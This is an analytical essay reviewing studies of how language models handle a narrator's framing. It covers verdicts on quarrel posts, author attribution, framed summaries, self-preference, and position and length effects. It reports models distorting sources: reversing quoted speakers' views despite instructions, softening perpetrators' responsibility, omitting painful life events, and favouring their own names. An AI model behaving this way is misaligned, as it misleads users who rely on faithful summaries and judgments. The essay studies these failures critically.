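The persuasion edits test the evidence view more directly. When a narrator reports that most people thought she overreacted, she gives the model new information that it would be odd to ignore. That kind of edit increased verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept could be a reasonable response.

The sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 points, although the researchers had expected it to help the narrator. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for Earl Grey because caffeine made her anxious, and he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models said no one was in the wrong. When the assertion of innocence replaced his question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude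 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

Under Bayes' rule, a denial can be evidence against the narrator. Suppose 30% of narrators in the wrong explicitly insist on their innocence, but only 20% of those in the right do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.67, and a denial should lower an undecided reader's probability that the narrator is in the right from 50% to 40%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a similar explanation, that the models treat self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-defense as a reason for suspicion.

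But besides adding a denial, the edit removed admissions of fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the altered versions, was instructed to remove or replace statements such as "I probably overreacted", and in one example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Many readers consider remorse when judging how much blame someone deserves, so the models may have reacted to the missing apology rather than to the denial. The edit also removed the question asked by the man with the tea, which had shown that he was open to correction. A version that kept the remorse and added the denial would separate these explanations, although "I felt bad, and I did nothing wrong" might be odd enough to affect a model's answer for other reasons.

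### What the point-of-view rewrites changed

The change from "I" to "she" cannot by itself explain the 24.3%, because the first-person rewrite kept the narrator as "I" and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite.

Both rewrites removed the forum's conventions, including its name, slang and abbreviations. A post that began "AITA" (short for the forum's "Am I the asshole?") now began "Am I at fault?" The forum's readers clear most posters of blame, so recognizing the forum from its conventions gives a model some evidence that the poster is not at fault. Bayes' rule would therefore predict a modest shift towards blame when a rewrite hides the forum.

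The experimenters also changed their question to match each version. For the original posts, the model had to decide whether the poster was "the asshole", using the forum's labels. For the rewrites, the labels were about fault. A guest who knocks over a vase is at fault for breaking it, but hardly anyone would call the guest an asshole. Some of the flips may therefore be correct, because the model was answering a different question.

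Even the six-point gap between the two rewrites can't be attributed to grammatical person alone. The third-person instructions also called for neutral language and for the narrator to appear as "the main person", so that version lost some of the narrator's slant along with the "I". A cleaner test would put both versions in the same plain English, use the same question for each and change only the pronouns. Farzi and colleagues changed a single label in their Wikipedia transcripts, which isolates the label's effect much better but doesn't test the effect of a narrator's wording.

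### The form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models the same posts in several formats, changing only how they asked for a verdict. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%, although the definitions of the verdicts were also slightly shorter in that version.

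Neither change provides any information about the quarrel, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader who only weighed evidence wouldn't change their verdict. This result is the biggest problem for the evidence view, because it shows that a model's verdict can change a lot for reasons unrelated to evidence. When the same model's verdict then changes under a new narrator, we can't assume that the model has learned something from the narrator.

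Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and call the format of the question the largest influence on the verdict, but their samples don't quite support that comparison. The format test used 100 posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. Half the posts therefore had an initial verdict of "no one" or "everyone" at fault, the two verdicts that change most easily. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts were "the other person is at fault", the most stable verdict. The measured effect of format would probably have been smaller on a representative set of posts.

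Verdicts changed most when the models weren't asked for one. The models received only the post, as if a user had pasted in a complaint without instructions, and a classifier sorted their free-form replies into the usual categories. Compared with the standard format, 55% of verdicts changed. The share putting the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no verdict. Human checkers often disagreed with the classifier about the exact category but mostly agreed with it on whether the reply blamed the narrator. So a model that blames the narrator when asked to judge may offer only sympathy and practical advice when given no instructions.

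If models reached their verdicts by working through the facts, longer reasoning should make the placement of the instructions matter less, but it helped little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking on and 67.8% with it off. The rate was 61.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 58.6% for V3, the related model without long reasoning. The gap was larger between o3-mini (78.4%) and GPT-4.1 (58.9%), but those two models differ in many other ways.

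The written reasoning of Claude, DeepSeek R1 and a fourth reasoning model, QwQ-32B, offers one possible explanation. According to an automatic grader, 58% of their reasoning texts favored one person within the first third, before properly considering both, and only 28% contained a serious attempt to check the conclusion. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the test varied the question rather than the narrator, so it doesn't show whether Haas's adverb would mislead a current reasoning model.

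### A named author

Knowing who wrote something can be good evidence about whether it is true. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the author's identity separately from the wording. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements on each of 24 topics, from mask rules to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. It rated every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with different attributions, most of them false, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models.

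When authorship was hidden, average ratings were above 0.90 for every pairing of writer and rater. Germani and Spitale take this as a sign that the models share broadly similar views, despite talk of "woke" or pro-Chinese systems. Because the ratings were already so high, naming an author could lower them but could hardly raise them.

Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered the average rating from all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's overall rating fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points. The models differed much more on international politics, where DeepSeek Reasoner's rating fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2, Mistral's by 4.5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a person from China.

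One example makes it hard to believe that a drop like this is a reasonable discount for an unreliable source. DeepSeek Reasoner gave 0.85 to a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty when the author was "a person", and 0 when the author was "a person from China". It explained that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle. But people who contradict their own government's position usually have less to gain, and often more to lose, than people who repeat it, so their statements are, if anything, better evidence. Similarly, Haas's admission that she muted the alarm deserves more belief than her use of the word "carelessly", because the admission hurts her.

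The model could reasonably have doubted that a Chinese person wrote the statement, but that would be a reason to distrust the label and leave the rating alone. Germani and Spitale think the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they expected its author to hold, which would mean they answered a different question from the one they were asked. Other examples fit this explanation. Grok 2 gave 0.95 to a statement supporting universal public healthcare when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it didn't match the American system. When DeepSeek Reasoner was told that it had written a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, its rating of the statement fell from 0.50 to 0.

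These examples were selected and are extreme. A 2.6-point drop like o3-mini's could still be an ordinary discount for writers who can't speak freely. One could test this by separating statements that match the Chinese government's position from those that oppose it. A model that weighs evidence should discount the matching statements more, since a writer under pressure would produce them whether or not they were true. In the Taiwan example, DeepSeek Reasoner rejected a statement that no such pressure could explain.

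## The view that models replace the narrator's framing with their own

On the third view, models replace the narrator's framing of a whole document with their own. DeepSeek Reasoner did something similar when it rejected a statement because it didn't match the views of a typical Chinese author. It was relying on its own idea of the author. Suppose the insurance clerk asks for a one-sentence summary of Haas's report and gets "Poor communication at a food depot led to the loss of 300 kg of fish." Haas blamed Pruitt, and Pruitt's report points to the muted alarm, but neither mentioned communication.

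If this view is right, Haas's adverbs matter less than she might hope, but the clerk still doesn't get a neutral account.

### Keeping, removing and adding a frame

A framed summary may owe its frame to the source or to the model, so a test of this view has to look at both texts. There are four combinations:

| | Summary framed | Summary not framed |
|---|---|---|
| Source framed | Frame kept, or swapped for another | Frame removed |
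| Source not framed | Frame added | Neutral throughout |

If the summary of Haas's report describes Pruitt as careless, the model has kept her frame, much as a summary of a medical abstract can repeat the abstract's spin. If the summary lists the door, the alarm and the fish without comment, the model has removed the frame. If the clerk submits only the depot's alarm log and the summary mentions carelessness, the model has added a frame.

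The "poor communication" summary belongs in the top left cell because both it and Haas's report are framed. But the two frames differ, and an experimenter who only checks whether each text is framed would wrongly count the summary as keeping the report's frame. An experimenter who never looks at the source can distinguish even less, because they count kept, swapped and added frames together.

### Summaries of news and product reviews

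Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, counted how many summaries from 27 systems were framed. The systems ranged from older models such as BART and GPT-2 to GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA. They summarized BBC News articles, each of which also had a one-sentence summary written by a person. A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative wording or assigning responsibility. For one article, the person wrote, citing a study, that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A system wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

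Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled 15,499 summaries by majority vote, and an expert in framing analysis labelled 320. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels, and considered 16.3% of the summaries they labelled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the machine labels. If the models label 60% of a system's summaries "framed", the corrected rate is 0.6 × 77.8% + 0.4 × 16.3%, or about 53%. Corrected rates can't fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, so the systems look more alike than they do in the raw labels.

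Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed their summaries more than people did. Nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate of about 53% for political news, and many of the larger models exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Smaller models often had lower rates than people, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that some of their summaries were too poor to express a frame. Models with extra training on this collection's human-written summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions, which suggests that the amount of framing depends partly on the style a model has learned.

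Pastorino and Moosavi didn't label the BBC articles, so their figures cover the left column of the table without separating its two cells. The word "scandal" could have come from the article. The people and the models summarized the same articles, though, so the higher rates suggest that the larger models kept or added more framing than people did. Length may explain some of the difference. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, and a person writing only one sentence has little room for interpretation, although the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19). All 320 texts that the expert labelled were written by models, so the correction may not suit the human summaries. All 27 systems were out of date by late 2026.

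Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, labelled the sources as well as the summaries. Their method therefore covers all four cells, though only for tone. Six models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews of up to 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words. GPT-4o-mini then classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The tone changed in 26.42% of cases on average. (The study also found that 10.12% of summaries leaned towards the start of the text, which is a position effect.)

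An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported 21.86% for four of these models. The increase came from two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. In replies to their reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B changed the tone of 27.8% of reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and that Gemma 3 27B changed the tone of 26.5% of reviews and 41.9% of interviews.

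The earlier version also gives the direction of each change. Averaged over its four models, as a share of all summaries, the changes were:

| Source | Tone removed | Tone added | Tone reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 14.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| News interviews | 13.0% | 10.4% | 0.3% |

With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries by three of the models and 21.2% of those by Phi-3-mini. With interviews, the models added tone almost as often as they removed it, usually by making a neutral interview sound negative. Most product reviews already have a clear tone, so the models had few chances to add one, and the low figure of 2.7% doesn't show that they are unlikely to do so when they can. Still, the summaries were more likely to drop a buyer's enthusiasm than to replace it with a different opinion.

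Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its ratings matched the buyers' stars 92% of the time. If it made independent errors at that rate on each review and each summary, about 15% of perfectly faithful summaries would appear to change tone. The measured rates on reviews for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models were similar, at 14.5% to 16.0%. The true share of false changes is likely to be below 15%, because a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is hard to classify in the same way. Labelling errors are a weaker explanation for the newer models' higher rates. The study also has no human summaries for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues accepted a peer reviewer's point that they hadn't shown whether models are better or worse than people.

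A change of tone can strongly affect readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test in which 70 people read either original reviews or model summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. But the researchers chose extreme examples, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the earlier version of the paper, this happened in only about 4% of review summaries. The more common change, from positive to neutral, might well make readers less likely to buy.

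### Summaries of life stories

People who describe their whole lives have much more invested in their interpretation than someone reviewing headphones, and they take longer to give it. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists on 154 interviews in which Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book. The interviews averaged about 3,500 words and had never been online, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. Three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B) summarized them. Every interview has a narrator, so this study covers only the top row of the table.

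According to a human-written summary of one woman's story, the training for her first job overwhelmed her so much that she didn't take it, and she slowly learned to take things one day at a time. Her parents had struggled for money, and both her brothers had severe health problems. Llama-3.1-8B left all of this out. It wrote that she "excelled and eventually became a top performer" as a secretary, and it listed gratitude, resilience and contentment among her values. The human summary is longer, but a short summary could still have mentioned the hardships.

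Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and found that the models consistently omitted or glossed over painful events. The summaries of one interview left out a brother's death. A woman talked in depth about being molested as a child, and the models didn't mention it, perhaps because their safety training discourages discussion of the subject. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the models made people's lives sound more positive than the people themselves did.

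Some summaries changed the meaning in other ways. One man described early success at school and then an addiction that he connected to his family, but in the summary, addiction had dominated his whole life. A Black interviewee described having few positive interactions with white people while growing up, which a model summarized as "hatred for white people". These examples show a model replacing the narrator's frame more clearly than the counts of framed summaries do, although a few examples can't show how often it happens.

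The experimenters' prompt may have encouraged the cheerful tone, because it asked the models to focus on how each person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values. Another part of the study avoids this problem by having the models summarize each interview again with one added sentence giving the interviewee's race and gender. With this sentence, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among the values of Black men. The interviewees' words were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the models associated with the label. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the differences they measured were small, and that some of these models may still be good enough for research.

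### Retelling an event from a chosen viewpoint

Users sometimes ask a model to supply a viewpoint. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 197 events since 2000 and asked it to speak as someone directly affected or as someone at a distance. For a gold mine collapse in Afghanistan, the speakers were a survivor and a government official. There was no narrator's document to keep or alter, so the study shows only what framing a model produces on request.

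Lamia and colleagues scored how far each answer leaned towards the typical language of the role and away from language about the event. Directly affected speakers averaged 0.458 and distant ones 0.384. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar gaps. Lamia and colleagues interpret the gap as exaggeration, but real survivors probably also talk more about themselves than officials do, and the study has no real testimony to compare with the models' versions.

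In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) started from real news articles and used newer models: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each of 1,923 articles, one model wrote a summary, averaging 304 words, and a story of about 200 words from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a neutral observer. The other two models then compared each text with the article. Park and colleagues didn't classify the articles as framed or unframed, but their method can detect changes in a frame that a simple count would miss.

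They were most interested in changes to who did what to whom. For example, a model might leave out who committed a harmful act, or turn a stated cause into something that merely happened first. At least one judge found an unjustified change of this kind in 6% to 10% of summaries and 24% to 40% of stories, depending on how serious the event was. Both judges found the same change in 0.4% of summaries and 6.4% of stories. The stories were shorter than the summaries, so the models had to cut more, which may explain part of the gap.

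The low figures for summaries are evidence against the view that models routinely replace the narrator's framing, because the insurance clerk would normally ask for a summary rather than a story. However, the summaries often stated a source's contested claim as fact. For example, "Haas says Pruitt was careless" would become "Pruitt was careless", which keeps Haas's framing but leaves the clerk unable to tell that it is hers.

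The stories often changed the responsibility for an event without getting any fact wrong. One article reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. Writing the story as a neutral observer, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The sentence is in the active voice and contradicts nothing in the article, but the man is no longer its subject. In a separate check, 562 stories about crimes, disasters and similar events did not contradict their articles, but at least one judge found a change in responsibility in 34.0% of them.

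Where the direction was clear, 67.4% of the changes that concerned a perpetrator reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. Part of this follows from the categories that Park and colleagues chose. Deleting the doer of a harmful act or weakening a cause will usually reduce blame, while inventing an incriminating detail falls into a different category. The differences between narrators are more informative:

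| Assigned narrator | Changes that reduced responsibility | Changes that increased it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 35 | 2 |
| Perpetrator | 165 | 72 |
| Victim | 65 | 58 |
| Bereaved family | 30 | 44 |

The neutral observer was the most lenient narrator, although the perpetrator should have been if the models had simply adopted the viewpoint they were given. This suggests that when these models are meant to sound neutral, they tend to write as if nobody did anything. However, the numbers for the neutral observer are small, and each article had only one narrator, so differences between the articles may explain some of the differences between narrators.

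People also disagree about which changes a narrator's viewpoint justifies. Three of the researchers relabelled 18 cases in which the judging models had disagreed on this question. One researcher accepted 15 of the changes as justified, and another rejected 12. All three agreed on only two cases. Anyone counting how often models replace a frame will therefore have to accept a fair amount of disagreement in the labels.

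*Fair or Framed?* reports a much plainer kind of replacement in news articles that seven models wrote from sets of political opinions. In 33% to 38% of quotations, the models altered a supporter's statement so that it expressed the opposite view, despite instructions not to distort anything. Building an article around single statements gives a model more freedom than summarizing one person's complaint. But a quotation is supposed to preserve the speaker's position, so this is a serious failure.

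### Whether a model favors text like its own

A model with its own framing and style might prefer narrators who already write that way. Suppose Haas asks a chatbot to polish her report, Pruitt types his on his phone, and the clerk uses the same chatbot to decide who was at fault. If the chatbot is prone to self-preference, Haas could have an advantage unrelated to the facts about the fish.

Researchers have often found that models rate their own writing above that of other models. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, discuss several explanations. The model's own text may be better, although some of the preference remains after researchers account for quality. The model may also favor familiar text, or it may recognize the text as its own and favor it for that reason. Earlier research found that recognition and preference are correlated, but this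 doesn't show that one causes the other. A model could rate a certain style highly and also write in it, as a person might imitate an admired author, and it would then rate that style highly whoever used it.

Lehr and colleagues separated identity from style by changing what a model was told about itself. They gave each model a list of good and bad words and asked it to put one of two model names next to each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favored their own names on 87% to 98% of the items when used through their public websites. GPT-4o showed no preference through the API, where no hidden instruction tells the model its name. When the researchers added an instruction saying that it was ChatGPT, it favored GPT over Gemini on 94% of items, compared with 0.2% when the instruction said that it was Gemini.

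GPT-4o's training and writing habits were the same in both conditions, so a familiar style can't explain the reversal. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash was told that it was ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell to about even instead of reversing. Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies connected to the model's stated identity.

These experiments show that a model can favor whatever it takes to be itself, but they mostly concern names rather than prose. Haas's polished report probably wouldn't mention the chatbot, so any advantage would have to come from the style or from the model recognizing its own work without a label.

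An experimenter could test this by having the clerk's chatbot and a rival each polish both reports without changing the facts or the slant. Some versions would name the true writer, some would name the wrong one, and some would name no one. If the chatbot's preference followed the labels even when they were false, the writer's supposed identity would be the cause. The rival could also write a version in the chatbot's style, to test whether the chatbot treats a narrator more favorably merely for sounding like it.

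Two of the experiments on verdicts and ratings provide tentative evidence. Germani and Spitale's four models agreed strongly with one another's statements when authorship was hidden, so no model could have favored its own text by much. But agreeing with a statement is different from judging how well it is argued. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, narrators fared slightly worse after Gemini 2.5 Flash retold their posts. This is only weak evidence against a general advantage for machine-polished complaints, because the retellings also differed from the originals in other ways and no judge read its own writing.

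Self-preference can also distort measurements of framing. Park and colleagues guarded against it by never letting a model family judge its own output. Pastorino and Moosavi's jury consisted entirely of OpenAI models, and GPT-4 wrote some of the summaries it labelled. If the jury labelled its own family's phrasing as neutral, the study would have underestimated how often GPT-4 framed the news.

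## The view that order and length explain the effect

Haas's report ends with the muted alarm, and Pruitt's begins with it. If a model gives extra weight to whatever comes first, it will focus on the alarm when it reads Pruitt's report and on the open door when it reads Haas's. Each narrator would then benefit from the order of the facts, but an experimenter who only counted verdicts might conclude that the model sides with the narrator.

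Narrators also decide how much to say. If Haas writes ten pages and Pruitt writes two paragraphs, the clerk's chatbot reads far more text from Haas's side, whatever the merits of her case.

The researchers cited below measured the effects of position or length, but none claims that these effects explain why a model might agree with a narrator. That connection is an inference from their results.

Narrators who are judged to be in the wrong seem to reveal the worst facts late. *BayesBench* (2026) divides 100 posts about personal quarrels into pieces of information, typically eight per post. Where the verdict went against the poster, damaging pieces made up 26% of the first third of the story and 54% of the last third. Only 14 posts had such a verdict, and the posters may simply have told events in the order they happened. This order would help the poster if a model favored early material and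 hurt the poster if it favored late material. The position view therefore doesn't predict that narrators will always gain, unlike the view that models side with the storyteller.

### Where position effects come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw on information from itself and the tokens before it, but not from later ones. This restriction is called causal masking. The first sentence of Haas's report can therefore influence how the model processes every later sentence, while the last sentence can influence only what follows the report.

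*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works out mathematically what this rule does before any training. In the simplest case, every token averages equally over itself and everything before it. Let x be a position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. The relative influence of the text at x is then:

influence = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the influence is 1 everywhere, so position makes no difference. With two layers, the influence of text a fraction x of the way through the document is ln(1/x), which is about 4.6 at 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. Early text has more influence because the first layer mixes some of it into later tokens, which the second layer then averages over. Each additional layer makes the advantage steeper.

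Another part of the design favors text near the end. Models use positional encodings to track where tokens are, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that common types of encoding weaken the influence of distant tokens. The model writes its answer after the document, so the closing paragraphs are nearest to the answer. If the start and the end both have an advantage, the middle has the least influence, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle".

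This theory describes a model's design, but training can strengthen or weaken these tendencies. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some models favor the beginning of a text and others the end, and the pattern also changes with the task and the length of the text.

### Finding a fact and choosing a side

The usual test of position puts the answer to a question in one of many documents and varies where that document appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents per question in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* and tested the one containing the answer at five positions, from first to last. They measured position bias as a model's accuracy at its best position minus its accuracy at its worst.

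In earlier research, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle. Li and colleagues found much smaller gaps on English questions: 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. They used 500 questions per language, so 2.1 points is about ten questions. Some of that is probably chance, because the gap is the best result minus the worst, and random variation alone would usually make it greater than zero. The accuracy of DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering varied even less with position.

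The problem persists in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic. On multiple-choice questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which of the four options was correct.

So a large recent model will probably find the muted alarm wherever Haas mentions it, at least in English. But finding a fact is different from deciding how much it matters, and order can still influence a model that has to choose between two options.

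In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, eight models compared two versions of an answer, labelled A and B. After the analysis allowed for the differences between the versions, most models still favoured one label, usually B. Only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in its overall preferences.

The dispute over the fish is closer to the court cases used in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The study took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the human judges. Some models wrote arguments for each party, and others decided who should win. When a model has to find a fact, an experimenter can detect a position effect by measuring accuracy, but cases like these have no agreed right answer, so the experimenter has to reverse the order of the parties and see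 whether the winner changes.

### What survives in a summary

People often ask for a summary of a long document rather than a verdict, and the position of a passage can affect both whether the summary includes it and how accurately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) studied accuracy in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, calling a summary faithful if the source supported its statements. Their six collections included news stories, scientific papers and sets of 100 documents, and average input length ranged from about 800 to 88,000 words. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and, for the longest inputs, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

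An automatic checker compared each sentence of a summary with every document or section and kept the best match, so a section didn't score badly just because the summary rarely mentioned it. In four of the six collections, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle of the input than to the beginning or end. If Haas put the muted alarm in the middle of a long report, a summary that mentioned it might still get the details wrong.

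The middle of a document may also be harder to summarize for reasons unrelated to position. To test this, Wan and colleagues reordered the documents and had GPT-4o summarize them again. They treated a document as important if it resembled a reference summary. With sets of 100 documents, the faithfulness score was 62.7% when the important documents came first, 66.5% when they were in the middle and 84.6% when they came last. With scientific papers averaging about 5,800 words, the order of the sections made almost no difference (91.5%, 92.2% and 91.7%).

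Wan and colleagues also added documents one at a time, and in some collections faithfulness fell at first and then rose. They suggest that models shift their focus to later material once the input is long enough. If so, the best place for Haas to put a fact would depend on the length of her report.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, isolated order much better. Ma collected 40 sets of news articles about abortion, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The articles ranged from 300 to 1,600 words but were similar in length within each set. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each set in all six possible orders and wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words each time.

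An article resembled the overview more when it came first, whatever its stance. Ma measured this with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. Average similarity was 0.021 to 0.038 higher for articles in first place than for those in second or third. Second and third place didn't differ reliably from each other. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in these scores. It had no reliable effect on two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support.

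Ma thinks the model adopts the vocabulary and argument structure of the first article. However, the study didn't measure the stance of the overviews. An overview could resemble an anti-abortion article because both cover the same court ruling, even if the overview is no more opposed to abortion. The result shows that coming first can give a text more influence when the texts are equally long, but it doesn't show that the model agrees with that text.

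*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) found that document order did not significantly affect older summarization models, except on one dataset where the training documents were partly sorted by relevance. But the study measured the quality of the summaries, and overall quality can stay the same when a summary moves closer to one source and further from another.

The size of a primacy effect also depends on how researchers define it. Alessa and colleagues divided each review or interview into thirds and counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. In the earlier version of their paper, 5.94% of summaries passed this threshold. Some may have passed because the buyer gave their main opinion in the opening sentence.

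### Novels and their endings

When summarising whole novels, models tend to emphasise the end instead. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The novels averaged about 147,000 tokens (roughly 110,000 words). Another model matched each summary sentence with the chapters it described, and its matches agreed fairly well with those of two human experts.

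On a scale from 0 at the start of the novel to 1 at the end, the average position was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about one chapter in a novel of average length (32 chapters). These averages don't show that people covered the novels fairly evenly, while GPT 5.4 concentrated noticeably on the final part. Two of the smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and GLM 4, did not lean toward the end, with averages of 0.49 and 0.51.

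Hicke and colleagues also had the models summarize the novels from just the title and author, relying on what they remembered from training. Across all nine models, these summaries had an average position of 0.53, compared with 0.56 to 0.57 when the models had the text. The novels were the same, so reading the text seems to have produced the extra emphasis on the ending. The summaries written with the text were also longer, which may have contributed.

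Hicke and colleagues checked which chapter one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, attended to most while writing each sentence. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the sentence described that chapter 86% to 95% of the time, depending on the prompt. In *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, this fell to between 25% and 33%. The model may have had trouble locating the relevant material in the longer book.

Emphasizing the ending is partly reasonable in a plot summary, because the ending settles what happened. In a complaint, though, the last page is more likely to contain the narrator's demands and self-justification. A summary that gave this page extra space would favor the narrator even if the model had no tendency to agree with her.

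### Reading whole political books

Length is harder to separate from viewpoint, because a longer slanted text usually contains more slanted material. Long conversations in which a user keeps adding to a one-sided story have the same problem.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read political texts of up to 80,000 words. Each model first answered 51 survey questions, such as whether it supported or opposed stricter gun control laws, and had to choose a side. It then read one text, summarized the parts that best captured the text's spirit, and answered the questions again. Seven of the 14 texts leaned conservative, including Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven leaned progressive, including the first volume of Marx's *Capital*.

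Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on average, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0%. Geng and colleagues report 13.5% for GPT-5, but their figures for the individual texts average 10.4%. The two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, changed 12.2% and 6.7%. The experiment involved no training. The models only had the text in context when they answered, although Geng's AIhub article, *The malleable mind* (2026), opens by describing Grok 4 as trained on the texts.

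Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far each answer moved away from the model's original position. Averaging their figures for each group of seven texts gives:

| Model | Answers changed, conservative texts | Answers changed, progressive texts | Points moved, conservative texts | Points moved, progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | 6.1 | −0.5 |
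| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | 37.4 | −0.2 |

The conservative and progressive texts clearly had different effects, and the models generally moved towards the politics of what they read. If only length mattered, the effects should have been similar. But this comparison is imperfect. The models gave mostly progressive answers at the start, as Geng and colleagues point out, so they had more room to move in a conservative direction.

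The study did not test a neutral text of the same length, such as 80,000 words about botany, or a re-run in which the models answered the questions twice without reading anything in between. The statistical tests compared the share of changed answers with zero, but a re-run would probably also change some answers. The 27.2% and 13.5% figures therefore combine the effects of viewpoint, length and the ordinary instability of the models' answers.

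Another part of the study gives a rough idea of how unstable the answers were. In that part, the models researched each text on the web and usually collected only short excerpts and summaries. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 10.6% and Grok 4 10.8%. If the answers were about equally unstable in both parts, instability can't explain most of the shift in GPT-5's or Grok 4's answers after reading, but it could explain most of the shift in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

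#### More text or more argument?

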